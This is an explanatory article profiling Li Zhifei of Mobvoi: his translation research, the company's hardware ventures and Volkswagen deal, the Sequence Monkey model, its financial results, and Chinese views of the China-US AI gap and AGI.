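# Li Zhifei of Mobvoi on Chinese large models, AGI and the China-US gap

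## Li Zhifei's career and what he learned from voice assistants

Li Zhifei (李志飞, also written Zhifei Li) is a Chinese computer scientist and businessman. He worked on machine translation at Google, left in 2012 to found the Beijing company Mobvoi (出门问问), and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Mobvoi sells speech and writing software, smart watches and voice recorders. It developed its first language model in 2020. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Li has commented publicly on whether a Chinese start-up can afford to train its own model, the gap between China and the United States in AI, and the prospects for machines that match people at most intellectual work. Readers sometimes confuse him with Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), the former head of Google's China business.

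Li is one of the few people in that debate who have built language software by both the old methods and the new ones. His company is also listed in Hong Kong, so its accounts give some idea of how his earlier bets turned out.

### Translation before large models

According to Mobvoi's *Annual Report 2025*, Li earned a first degree in thermal engineering from Nanjing in 1999 and a master's in computer applications in 2002. The report also lists two doctorates in computer science, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2005 and Johns Hopkins University in the United States in May 2010.

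At Johns Hopkins he worked on Joshua, a free program for building translation systems. *Joshua* (Li, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2009) introduced the program that March, with Li as the first of eight authors. He is also listed first on *Demonstration of Joshua* (2009), published that August, and on the poster for *Joshua 2.0* (2010). The first author has usually done most of the work, and the references in the demonstration paper are consistent with that, since they link several of the program's components to earlier papers with Li as lead author.

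Joshua learned to translate from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. It extracted rules from them, each matching a pattern in one language with a pattern in the other. A French-English rule might pair "ne X pas" with "do not X", where X stands for any phrase that another rule can translate. An n-gram language model estimated how natural a string of English words was by counting how often short word sequences occurred in English text. The decoder then searched through combinations of rules for the translation with the best total score, dropping weak candidates early because there were too many to try them all. A last module adjusted the weight of each score until the output came as close as possible to human translations.

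One of Li's contributions addressed a flaw in that search. The rules often lead to the same English sentence by several routes, and the sentence's probability is split among them. Suppose three routes lead to sentence A, each with probability 0.1, and one route leads to sentence B with probability 0.2. A program that looks for the best single route picks B, although A is more likely, at 0.3 in total. Adding up every route exactly takes too much computation, so Li, Jason Eisner and Sanjeev Khudanpur devised an approximation that accounts for all of them and is practical to compute.

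Joshua came fourth of 16 in a 2009 comparison of French-English translation systems. It scored 26.52 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and Google's system came first with 31.14. Li joined Google the following year.

A large model (大模型, the usual Chinese term, most often for a language model) replaces these separate parts with one neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first and usually most expensive stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment over a vast body of text, and each error shifts the numbers slightly. Further training on sample requests and answers makes the network usable as an assistant. It can translate without anyone writing or extracting translation rules, because its training text contained enough of both languages. The same network also summarises, answers questions and writes code.

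Joshua's language model also predicted words, but only by counting and only from the few words before. Neural networks trained on paired sentences first displaced systems like Joshua. *OpenNMT* (2017) already describes these networks as widely used and as a remarkable improvement, particularly in human evaluations. General models then took over translation as one task among many. Most of the technology Li had helped to build was out of date within about ten years of his second doctorate.

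### From an app to a watch

Li worked at Google from May 2010 to August 2012, on algorithms for its translation model. He told TechRadar, in *Redefining the next generation of human machine interaction*, that the thinking behind Mobvoi began there. His fullest account of the early years is in China Money Network's interview *Google-Backed Mobvoi Dreams Of Powering Smart Hardware Revolution*, released by the China Money Podcast on 8 September 2017. In it he dates his interest in speech to 2005 and calls the subject a blank field at the time, even in the United States. This overstates the case, since speech recognition had decades of research behind it by then, and Li's address on the Joshua papers was the Center for Language and Speech Processing.

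Commercially, he reasoned that touch screens and keyboards were awkward on a phone and that speech would be more natural. He used early money from Sequoia Capital and ZhenFund to build an app that answered spoken questions, much like Apple's Siri. The name Mobvoi joins the first letters of "mobile" and "voice".

Li says people had to find the app, download it, open it and press a button before they got anything from it. He looked for places where speaking was clearly easier than touching. According to Pandaily's *Mobvoi's Li Zhifei*, he took the idea from Google Glass, computerised spectacles that failed commercially but were used mainly by voice because they were inconvenient to touch. A watch has a similar constraint. Mobvoi released its first TicWatch in 2015, and Google invested because it needed a Chinese voice-search partner for its watch software.

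Li chose watches for a business reason too. He thought a start-up had little room in a mature category such as phones and could not create a new category alone, so it should enter one that was just emerging. Mobvoi had no hardware experience, so Li hired many engineers from Nokia, which was laying off staff in Beijing, and kept his team in Nokia's office. He said the slower pace of hardware took getting used to, because software can go online once it is written, while a device takes months or longer. By 2017 he put watch sales at 200,000 to 300,000 a year in China and around 100,000 abroad.

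Mobvoi then released speakers, earphones and a talking rear-view mirror, but price became a problem. Its speaker cost RMB 1,399, while Xiaomi, a phone maker that sells household devices at very thin margins, charged RMB 299 for its own. Li answered that he was after richer customers. Hardware also brought costs that software does not have. Mobvoi's *Interim Report 2024* (2024) attributes a fall in the company's cost of sales mainly to smaller write-downs and less out-of-date stock. In the 2025 annual accounts, software had a gross margin of 86.7%, and the remaining figures imply about 19% for hardware.

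Li's one testable forecast in the 2017 interview was that within five or ten years most devices would be voice-enabled devices "instead of mobile phones", and that companies like his would be the natural players. The ten years end in September 2027, and the phone is still the device most people carry. In his letter in the 2025 annual report, Li promises hardware that is "no longer limited to being an extension of mobile phones", which comes close to conceding that Mobvoi's earlier hardware was limited in this way.

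### Volkswagen

Cars suited voice assistants better, because drivers' hands and eyes are busy and carmakers could pay for the technology. In March 2017 Mobvoi and Volkswagen agreed on a joint venture for in-car assistants, and Volkswagen bought Mobvoi shares for US$140 million, according to Mobvoi's listing prospectus, *Global Offering* (2024). (Press reports often give US$180 million.) Volkswagen added US$15 million in 2019. The venture had spent about RMB 253 million on research and development by the end of 2021 and lost RMB 37 million that year.

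The partners then separated under an October 2021 agreement. Volkswagen bought Mobvoi's stake in the venture for US$15 million and sold its Mobvoi shares back for US$17 million, about a ninth of what it had paid for them. No independent valuer set either price.

A third transaction shaped Mobvoi's accounts more than either of these. From October 2021 the company licensed intellectual property to a customer that the prospectus calls "Automotive Sub A", and that KrASIA's *Sequence Monkey* and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, identify as Volkswagen. The prospectus and the annual report together give these figures:

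| Year | Total revenue (RMB million) | From the licence (RMB million) | Share of revenue | Operating result (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 397.9 | 3.2 | 0.8% | −61.8 |
| 2022 | 500.2 | 213.0 | 42.6% | +71.6 |
| 2023 | 507.1 | 138.8 | 27.4% | −47.5 |

The 2022 amount was RMB 213 million. KrASIA mistakenly gives it as RMB 2.13 billion, which would be more than four times the company's revenue.

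Between 2021 and 2025, Mobvoi made an operating profit only in 2022, when this contract paid most. The prospectus presents the deal as a precedent for selling to other carmakers, but it appears less repeatable than that because the licence began in the same month as the agreement to separate. The next carmaker to sign brought in RMB 4.0 million in 2023 and then signed a contract worth RMB 1.2 million.

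The Volkswagen work ended in June 2023. In the first half of 2024, revenue fell 37.9% from a year earlier, and revenue from enterprise customers fell 93.4%. Mobvoi prefers a comparison that excludes the licence, under which revenue grew 32.2%. That is a fair way to look at the rest of the business, but it also shows how much Mobvoi had depended on one customer. By the company's own calculation, excluding the licence turns an adjusted profit of RMB 55.8 million for early 2023 into a loss of RMB 83.0 million.

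### UCLAI

In September 2020, while the Volkswagen venture was still running, Mobvoi bought two training companies with its own shares. One taught children to code and the other taught English. Together they lost about RMB 94 million in 2021. Early in 2022, Mobvoi gave up control of the first and its entire stake in the second, citing the changing environment in the training industry.

Mobvoi's other direction was language models, and in 2020 it developed UCLAI, short for "universal Chinese Language AI". KrASIA, in its history of the company, links this to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced that year and in which Mobvoi saw the potential of AI-generated content, or AIGC, the Chinese industry's name for text, speech, images and video made by generative models. Li names three turning points for the company, according to Pandaily's *AI Company Mobvoi to Go Public in Hong Kong*: hardware in 2015,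 software subscriptions around 2019 and generative AI in 2020. His list follows the ways the company tried to earn money, but leaves out the carmaker responsible for its best year.

UCLAI could understand and generate text, but of the three main products compared in Mobvoi's prospectus, only the 2022 writing assistant used it. Moyin Workshop, a voiceover tool for video makers that also dates from 2020, ran on dedicated speech models. The company's talking avatars did too, with further models for the image. All AIGC products together brought in 8.0% of revenue in 2022, or roughly RMB 40 million, while the Volkswagen licence and the smart devices accounted for 82%. Mobvoi had a head start in language models when ChatGPT appeared, but it did not yet depend on them for its income. It released UCLAI's successor, Sequence Monkey (序列猴子), in April 2023.

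### What he took from it

Asked in 2017 how an AI company survives, Li said it must have products and put its technology into them. According to China Money Network's paraphrase, he considered selling AI services to other firms for a fee a poor business, because growth means chasing more orders, which drives prices down, and Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent could give the same service away. In the same interview, he made an exception for partners that already had their own product, such as Volkswagen. The Volkswagen contract that later dominated Mobvoi's revenue was therefore consistent with his stated strategy, though it exposed him to much of what he disliked about working to order. Mobvoi concluded in its 2024 interim report that it would no longer add revenue from traditional project work. The company issued that report under Li's chairmanship, but it is weaker evidence of his own thinking than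 the interview.

His explanation of why voice assistants disappointed is harder to accept. In 2017 he blamed access and habit. The app took too many steps, he said, and although voice control existed for televisions and air conditioners, "people are not really using it". He expected that to change as the market matured. But ChatGPT reached a huge number of people through a web page with a text box, which had most of the inconvenience Li had blamed for his app's troubles. That suggests the larger obstacle was how little the assistants could understand and do.

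According to its prospectus, Mobvoi used to maintain separate models for speech, text and images, which was expensive, and a weak stage in such a chain could cause errors in later stages. For instance, an assistant that mishears a street name will search for the wrong street, however good its search is. Joshua had a similar structure, with rules, a language model and a decoder.

Li has been more consistent about hardware. The argument for it has stayed much the same from one device to the next, even after a decade of thin margins. Lei, a co-founder, told the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department that the TicWatch was "one platform" for delivering speech interaction. In 2025, Li similarly called a voice recorder a carrier for software, TMTPost reported in *AIGC Firm Mobvoi Unveils AI Hardware TicNote*.

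Li makes his case in WeChat posts, podcasts, press interviews and the chairman's letters in Mobvoi's annual reports. The posts are sometimes self-deprecating. In one, he joked that the best plan for a Chinese AI company was to become an internet celebrity and then sell goods online, and that he sold premium hardware only "because I'm not handsome enough and my Mandarin is terrible". The letters are written to reassure investors.

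Li has had a large financial interest in the subject throughout. Before the 2024 listing, he held 26.72% of Mobvoi through Mobvoi AGI Limited, a company named after artificial general intelligence. At the offer price of HK$3.70 to HK$4.10 a share, that stake was worth HK$1.39 billion to HK$1.54 billion. By June 2024, new shares had diluted it to 25.03%, and he also held options on about 15 million more shares.

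## ChatGPT, Mobvoi's own model and the case for a large-model start-up

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users two months later, according to 沈 (2023), a reporter at Wenhui Daily. Li started working harder almost immediately. In May 2023 he told the South China Morning Post that he had been "quite hard-working in the past five months", or since about December. He used to wake at eight on weekdays and often stayed in bed a little longer. "Now I immediately get up and start working," he said (Qu, *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave*).

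Reports differ on the aim of the plan Li announced in February 2023. Caixin's *Chinese AI Firm Gunning for ChatGPT* (2024) describes it as a Chinese version of ChatGPT, while TechNode's *Google-backed Mobvoi rolls out ChatGPT rival* (2023) describes it as a Chinese version of OpenAI. A company with a decent language model can build a product like ChatGPT, but OpenAI is a laboratory that spends very large sums on research into better models.

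Mobvoi could not have paid for the laboratory. According to TMTPost's *From Big Tech to AI Startups* (2023), OpenAI spent US$416 million on computing and data in 2022, and ChatGPT cost US$75 million a month to run. Mobvoi's 2022 revenue was RMB 500.2 million, or about US$74 million.

Li also had better-funded competition at home. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in the same month that he would "build China's OpenAI". He put in US$50 million of his own money, and by April venture capital firms had committed US$230 million to his next funding round. Mobvoi had raised about US$233 million in total, over seven rounds between 2013 and 2019, KrASIA reported. Li's advantages were a team that had worked on language models since 2020 and software that people already paid for. Wang stepped back because of ill health that June, and Meituan bought his company.

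### Sequence Monkey

Mobvoi launched Sequence Monkey on 20 April 2023. Li said it had tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. A smaller model is not necessarily worse. In 2022 DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-3 and had been trained on far more text.

That size was also affordable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, in the text. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens would therefore need 6 × 30 billion × 600 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²³, operations. An Nvidia A100, a standard training chip at the time, performed perhaps 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run would take about 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 1,000 chips. At US$2 per chip-hour, that would cost around half a million dollars.

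These numbers are illustrative, not Mobvoi's own, and they leave out salaries, data preparation, failed runs and the cost of serving customers. Still, they help explain how so many Chinese companies could produce a first model within months. Keeping up is harder, because each new generation of competing models makes the last one less useful.

KrASIA credited Sequence Monkey with abilities in knowledge, dialogue, mathematics, logic, reasoning and planning, but gave no test scores. Mobvoi presented four tools alongside it:

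- Mozhuan Writing drafts text and adjusts to its users' ratings and preferences.
- Yan Zhi Hua makes still or animated images from a description or another picture.
- Moyin Workshop, called DupDub outside China, turns a script into a voiceover. The user picks one of thousands of voice styles or describes a voice in words, and can then make it sound calm, sad or happy.
- Weta365 supplies more than 100 realistic 3D presenters and over 100 voices for short videos and livestreams.

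KrASIA's claim that the new model enabled Mobvoi to develop all of these can't be quite right, because Moyin Workshop was older and the voiceovers and avatars ran on other models. A language model can write the script that an avatar reads, but customers could get a script elsewhere. Much of Mobvoi's AIGC business therefore depended less on its own large model than the launch implied.

### The case for training one anyway

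By November 2023 China had more than 100 large models, according to an incomplete count reported by 沈. Chinese media called the rush to build them the hundred-model war (百模大战). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups competed in a market where the government blocked OpenAI's and Google's services, according to The Information. In June 2023 TMTPost complained in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* that the models were much alike and had got no further than launch events.

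Li had seen this kind of competition coming in 2017, and his answer then was for a company to put the technology into its own products. He took the same approach with Sequence Monkey, which he launched with four tools attached. That spring, Li Di, chief executive of the chatbot company Xiaoice, told the magazine China Entrepreneur that a large model needs an ecosystem, because users' feedback improves the model and commercial returns pay for further investment. The need for an ecosystem helps a company that already sells products, provided enough people use them.

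One good reason for a company to train its own model, rather than build products on somebody else's, is that the supplier can withdraw access. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would cut off their access to its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. A company that relied only on OpenAI's model would have had to find a new supplier. On 26 June Mobvoi offered to move the affected developers to Sequence Monkey, with a compatible interface, a subsidy of 200 million tokens and technical support, according to Moomoo's *出门问问为OpenAI API用户推出一键搬家计划*, a repost of a TMTPost item. Alibaba and Baidu courted the same developers that week.

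There is also a technical argument for a company training its own base model. Unisound, another listed Chinese company with a long record in speech technology, makes it in its half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六個月中期業績公告* (2026). Unisound still trains its own model and argues that this lets it change the parameters and even the architecture to suit a customer, which gives better performance at lower cost. It adds that knowing how training works helps its staff judge new techniques. Its current model, U2, has 260 billion parameters but activates only about 10 billion at a time, which keeps it cheap to run.

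Unisound's revenue rose 38.7% in the first half of 2026, to RMB 561.7 million, so a voice company can train its own model and grow. It also lost RMB 238.7 million in the same period. Charging customers directly to use the model brought in just under RMB 30 million, about 5% of revenue, while enterprise services brought in RMB 478 million, or 85%. Unisound's staff work at customers' sites, fitting the software to their procedures. This is close to the work that Li considered a poor business in 2017 and that Mobvoi has since stopped taking on more of.

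### Two other answers

Zhou Ming, a former deputy head of Microsoft Research Asia who founded the language-software company Langboat, advised start-ups not to chase large models and burn money, and recommended a cheaper course, in China Daily's *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (2023). Will Duan, a former vice-president of Roblox China, expected China to have its own large models, but he chose to have his company, Proximai, work on applications rather than enter an already crowded field.

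Zhou's advice has become easier to follow since then. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers now publish the weights (trained parameters) of their models, so anyone can download and adapt them. A start-up that does so can't lose access to the copy it holds, and it can tailor the model to its customers without paying for pretraining. However, it gives up the freedom to redesign the architecture, and it has no guarantee that the next version will be free. These drawbacks seem minor for a company selling voiceovers and writing tools.

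Liang Wenfeng took the opposite view. He ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, which named its new model-building organisation DeepSeek in May 2023. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) described DeepSeek as wanting to study artificial general intelligence as well as reproduce ChatGPT, at a time when many start-ups were changing direction or retreating because the big companies had arrived. High-Flyer paid for the research, so DeepSeek needed neither early products nor outside investors. Li could not have copied this, because Mobvoi had to earn or raise its research budget, and its existing investors held shares that they could, in some circumstances, require the company to buy back.

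The experience of Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, supports Zhou. Investors valued it at US$1 billion in 2023, but by January 2025 it had stopped training very large models, and Lee cited limits on chips and financing, according to Longport. ByteDance was reportedly about to spend US$7 billion on large models that year.

Zhou's advice was too sweeping, because other start-ups have done well from pretraining. DeepSeek's R1 model beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests in early 2025. Zhipu, which develops its own models in Beijing, had gone public by January 2026 (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). According to Willison's *110 posts tagged "ai-in-china"* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks, at half the price of Opus.

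These companies treated the model as their main business, without also trying to sell smart watches, and found the money to train one generation after another. The case for Li's approach, a mid-sized model supporting a broad range of products, is much weaker. DeepSeek's low prices weakened it further by setting off a price war among Chinese providers and leaving little room for anyone charging for access to a lesser model.

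### The Hong Kong listing

Mobvoi applied to list in Hong Kong in May 2023, a month after it launched Sequence Monkey. In April 2024 it offered 84.568 million shares at no more than HK$4.10 each, reserving about 90% of them for international investors. Trading was due to begin on 24 April. A file name on the prospectus cover includes the words "Project ReOpenAI", apparently the deal's working title.

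Caixin calculated that the offer would raise HK$346.7 million (US$44.3 million) at the top price, less than Wang Huiwen had put into his start-up from his own money. The new shares made up roughly 6% of the company, which would be worth about HK$6.1 billion at that price.

Mobvoi can be called the first AIGC stock only if the term is defined narrowly. SenseTime and iFlytek, two larger Chinese AI companies, were already listed and had both released large models in 2023. AIGC was still a small part of Mobvoi's revenue in 2022, the last full year before it applied to list.

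### The accounts since the launch

Mobvoi's revenue stayed just above RMB 500 million in 2022 and 2023, then fell to RMB 390.3 million in 2024 and RMB 323.0 million in 2025. The early part of that record is better than it looks. Without the Volkswagen licence, revenue rose from about RMB 287 million in 2022 to RMB 368 million in 2023, the year of Sequence Monkey, and the RMB 390.3 million of 2024 was a further increase. The fall in 2025 has no such excuse. The annual report gives these figures for the last two years:

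| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 390.3 | 323.0 | −17.2% |
| of which software | 238.1 | 148.8 | −37.5% |
| of which hardware | 152.2 | 174.2 | +14.4% |
| Research and development | 136.9 | 77.7 | −43.2% |
| Selling and marketing | 196.0 | 126.6 | −35.4% |
| Administration | 88.3 | 40.0 | −54.7% |
| Operating loss | 207.1 | 67.8 | −67.3% |
| Loss for the year | 721.5 | 68.9 | −90.5% |
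| Adjusted loss | 210.3 | 57.5 | −72.6% |

A good model of its own should have helped Mobvoi most in software. The company blames the drop on stronger competition in China and on the rapid improvement of large language models, which led some enterprise customers to put off buying. It had also chosen to spend less on finding new customers. The delayed purchases are awkward for Li's strategy because they resulted from the rapid improvement he had correctly predicted. Hardware, which has thinner margins than software, supplied 53.9% of revenue in 2025.

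In his letter to shareholders, Li highlights the 90.5% fall in the annual loss. Most of that fall comes from the end of an accounting charge. Before the listing, investors held preferred shares that the company might one day have to buy back, so Mobvoi counted them as a debt. Whenever the buy-back price rose, it recorded the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. This is why Mobvoi made an operating profit in 2022 but reported a loss of RMB 669.8 million for the year. The charge came to RMB 480.5 million in 2024. On listing, the preferred shares became ordinary shares and the debt disappeared. Total liabilities fell from RMB 4.54 billion at the end of 2023 to RMB 221 million a year later.

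The adjusted loss, which excludes that charge, listing costs and share-based staff pay, fell 72.6%. This is a better measure of the improvement, which is still large. All of it came from lower spending, since gross profit fell by RMB 41.7 million.

Li also writes in his letter that "operating costs" fell by 54.7%, and he presents this as a result of reorganising the company around AI. The percentage matches the fall in administrative expenses alone, which fell partly because Mobvoi had spent RMB 17.9 million on its listing in 2024 and had no such expense in 2025. Research, selling and administrative expenses together fell by 42.0%.

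The company did need to save money. Its net current assets (cash and other short-term assets minus short-term debts) fell from RMB 309.6 million to RMB 200.7 million during 2025, and its bank loans grew from RMB 20 million to RMB 51 million.

It is unclear whether Mobvoi still trains a large model. Neither Li's letter nor the management's review of the 2025 results mentions Sequence Monkey. The letter describes Shadow AI, the program behind Mobvoi's voice recorders, as "self-developed AI Agent software", but a company can write such software and run it on another developer's model. Mobvoi attributes the cut in research spending partly to dropping inefficient projects, which it doesn't name. It still spends about US$11 million a year on research for devices and software together. That would be enough to adapt an open model or train a small one, but ByteDance's reported budget for large models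 in 2025 was about 650 times as much.

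## The China-US gap and when AGI might arrive

By March 2025 Mobvoi was running some of its products on models from DeepSeek, the lab Liang Wenfeng had set up with his hedge fund's money less than two years earlier. The gap between Chinese and American models had come to matter to Li's business, because Chinese companies had lost official access to OpenAI's models and the quality of Mobvoi's software depended partly on how good the Chinese ones were.

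The sources consulted contain no dated estimate by Li of the China-US gap, no response by him to OpenAI's video model Sora, and no definition or forecast by him of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans). He may have given his views on WeChat or in podcasts. Mobvoi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024*, issued the following March, touches on DeepSeek and AGI, but it gives the company's position, which is not necessarily Li's.

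### Sora

In mid-February 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, a model that generates videos from written descriptions. *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024) reports that within days Weibo users were debating whether Sora had widened the China-US gap again. *OpenAI's Sora pours 'cold water' on China's AI dreams* (Feng and Jiang) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, likened the news to a "barrel of cold water poured down China's head". ByteDance admitted that its own video generators were far behind.

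The start-up Aishi planned to pass Sora's level in three to six months (Du and Guan, 2024, *Sora Takes Another Step Forward*), and Shengshu, another start-up, promised to match it within the year. But the Sora team still called its work a research project and had no date for opening it to the public. The start-ups were therefore mostly comparing themselves with clips that OpenAI had selected, which show a model at its best and give little evidence of how often it fails.

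By July, the short-video company Kuaishou was showing a similar tool, Kling, at an AI conference in Shanghai. The reporter for Fortune (2024) called it "genuinely impressive" among rows of chatbots, though one visitor's impression can't establish that it was as good as Sora. The conference took place about five months after Sora, so Aishi's timetable was at least realistic for the industry.

Shan names four causes of the gap:

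- **Chips.** American export controls kept Nvidia's best processors out of China. Zhou put the national stock at about 500,000, while Meta or Microsoft might each buy millions.
- **Data.** Censorship and companies' reluctance to share had left a shortage of good Chinese text. One Chinese team said it had about a tenth as much Chinese training data as English.
- **Talent.** In 2022, 42% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China, although 47% had taken their first degree in China.
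- **Original research.** Chinese companies put money into products that the market wanted and neglected basic science. Shan considers this the most serious of the four.

The argument about data has held up least well for video. Shan expected Chinese rivals to struggle for footage because the state tightly regulates film and television. But Kuaishou and ByteDance run apps where users upload huge numbers of clips, which may have given them an advantage. The argument that Chinese text is scarce is more convincing. At the Shanghai conference, Fortune's reporter noticed that most chatbots were set up for English prompts and suspected that many ran on foreign models. A Chinese model trained mainly on English text could have had the same weakness.

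Chips also matter less for video. Digital Today explains that video models need fewer parameters than the best language models, so companies can develop them with less computing power. It also quotes an assessment that American companies had slowed down on video while competing over language models.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue the Sora product, which closed on 26 April. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes the closure to operating costs, competition and a change of priorities. Chinese rivals may have contributed to the competition, but the closure is poor evidence that OpenAI had fallen behind them technically, because a company with an excellent video model could still decide that its chips would earn more elsewhere.

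The products Mobvoi listed for 2024 included talking avatars, a tool that turns pictures into video, a model that analyses existing footage, and dubbing that keeps the speaker's voice and matches the lips. It apparently did not try to build its own Sora. These were sensible choices for a company of its size, and most extended products it already sold.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek was about four months behind.

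Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, rated DeepSeek's models level with OpenAI's, while Fortune (2026), looking back in June, placed DeepSeek "a few steps behind" the GPT-4-class models of the time. DeepSeek's R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, which supports Wu's view. Fortune's view makes more sense for a broader comparison, since R1 handled only text and OpenAI's models also handled images and speech.

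Fortune repeats DeepSeek's claim that training cost only US$6 million. The claim goes back to DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a processor with reduced capabilities that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of US$2 an hour:

2.788 million × US$2 ≈ US$5.6 million

That covers the final training of V3. It leaves out staff, earlier research, failed experiments and the additional training that produced R1.

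Part of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If every parameter had been used for every token, the total would have been about 18 times as high. Wu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes DeepSeek's approach as using software to make up for hardware. This weakens the idea that a chip shortage determines the size of the gap, but chips still matter, because a laboratory with the same methods and ten times the hardware could train a larger model or run many more experiments.

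DeepSeek also partly answers Shan's complaint about original research, because it published new methods. But OpenAI had already shown that R1's general approach could work. Shan had argued that China's system could catch up quickly when it had a clear target, but doubted whether it would produce the next breakthrough. R1 is consistent with both views.

The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 cost US$5.6 million, a little under a third of what Mobvoi spent on research in 2024, so the cost of that run does not explain why Mobvoi had no similar model. DeepSeek had a specialised team, a large supply of chips and money for the experiments that came before the final run.

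Mobvoi drew a more flattering lesson from DeepSeek's popularity, saying in the results announcement that it was "even more convinced" that product companies able to keep improving a model had the surest prospects of growth. Its strategy, which it called "product and model integration", fed data from the products back into training, much like the ecosystem that Xiaoice's Li Di had called for in 2023. Mobvoi's AIGC tools had more than 10 million registered users at the end of 2024, over a million of them paying.

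This could well work for a narrow task. If customers keep correcting the rhythm of a synthetic voice, a company can train its speech model on the corrections. But those corrections would do little for mathematics or programming, where DeepSeek was strong. DeepSeek's success is also an odd example for Mobvoi to choose, because DeepSeek had hardly any products when it built its models. Mobvoi benefited most directly from having products, because it could put DeepSeek's models straight into them.

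In the announcement, Mobvoi names DeepSeek alongside Sequence Monkey as a source of intelligence for a mobile robot with a digital face, and promises to build DeepSeek into its devices. Mobvoi also claimed that its own work on agents, language models and avatars had reached "internationally leading standards", but gave no comparison with an American model to support this. Its use of DeepSeek's models is better evidence than this claim of what the company thought of the competition.

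Mobvoi's Sequence Monkey passed several certifications for Ascend, Huawei's family of AI processors and one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia. Being able to run on Ascend chips protects a company against further export controls, but the certifications do not show which chips Mobvoi used for training.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Someone who says China is six months behind may be counting the time between comparable releases. Others compare test scores, or the number of chips and the money available for training. The gap can narrow on one of these measures while it widens on another.

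Test scores have an upper limit. Suppose an American model scores 80% on a test and a Chinese one 60%, and a year later their successors score 97% and 94%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to three, but perhaps only because the test has become too easy for both.

Time has its own complications. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If a rival were six months behind on the same curve, it would manage tasks of about 8.5 hours, a difference of 18.5 hours. One year earlier on that curve, the leader would have managed 2.7 hours and the rival about 50 minutes,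 less than two hours apart. The delay is six months in both cases, yet the difference in what the models can do has grown tenfold. (The rival is imaginary, and METR did not make this comparison.)

The United States has its largest lead in computing resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at US$650 billion. At AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Chinese executives said American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as their own, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. They said the shortage forced them to concentrate on current projects. This may explain why a Chinese company whose current model scores well still worries about its next one.

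Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned at the same meeting that the gap might be widening, although recent open releases gave the opposite impression. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%. He added that "20 percent is already very optimistic", Egypt Independent reported.

Two months later, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, said that the best American models were still a step ahead on key benchmarks but that the gap had "narrowed dramatically in 2025". Tang and the commission can both be right. Benchmarks measure models already released, while Tang also had to think about what his competitors could afford to train next. His company had just gone public, so he had little commercial reason to exaggerate how far behind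 it was.

Tang and Lin's account of the gap is more useful than Mobvoi's because both trained models that competed directly with American ones and knew what they could not do with the chips they had. Li's company, by then, could sell a voice recorder that used DeepSeek's model, so a Chinese model somewhat behind the best American one might still be good enough for its purposes.

The gap looked smaller again by the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, at least six months earlier than many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected. American start-ups and large companies were already using Chinese models to save money. Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro roughly matched its American rivals on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

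Fortune's comparison is a journalist's judgement and Moonshot chose its own tests, so neither measures the gap precisely. They do make Tang's warning look too gloomy as a description of released models in 2026. Lin's estimate has not been disproved, because he was talking about overtaking the leaders, which is harder than approaching them, and his period does not end until between January 2029 and January 2031. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, which companies may hold back for a long time, as happened with Sora in 2024.

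### AGI

Mobvoi uses the term AGI freely. It appears on the cover of the 2024 prospectus, beside "AIGC" and "CoPilot", and in the name of the company through which Li held his shares. In the March 2025 announcement, Mobvoi called its year "a key step toward the evolution of AGI" and said it was striving for "a future driven by AGI". It did not say what AGI would be able to do or when anyone might build it.

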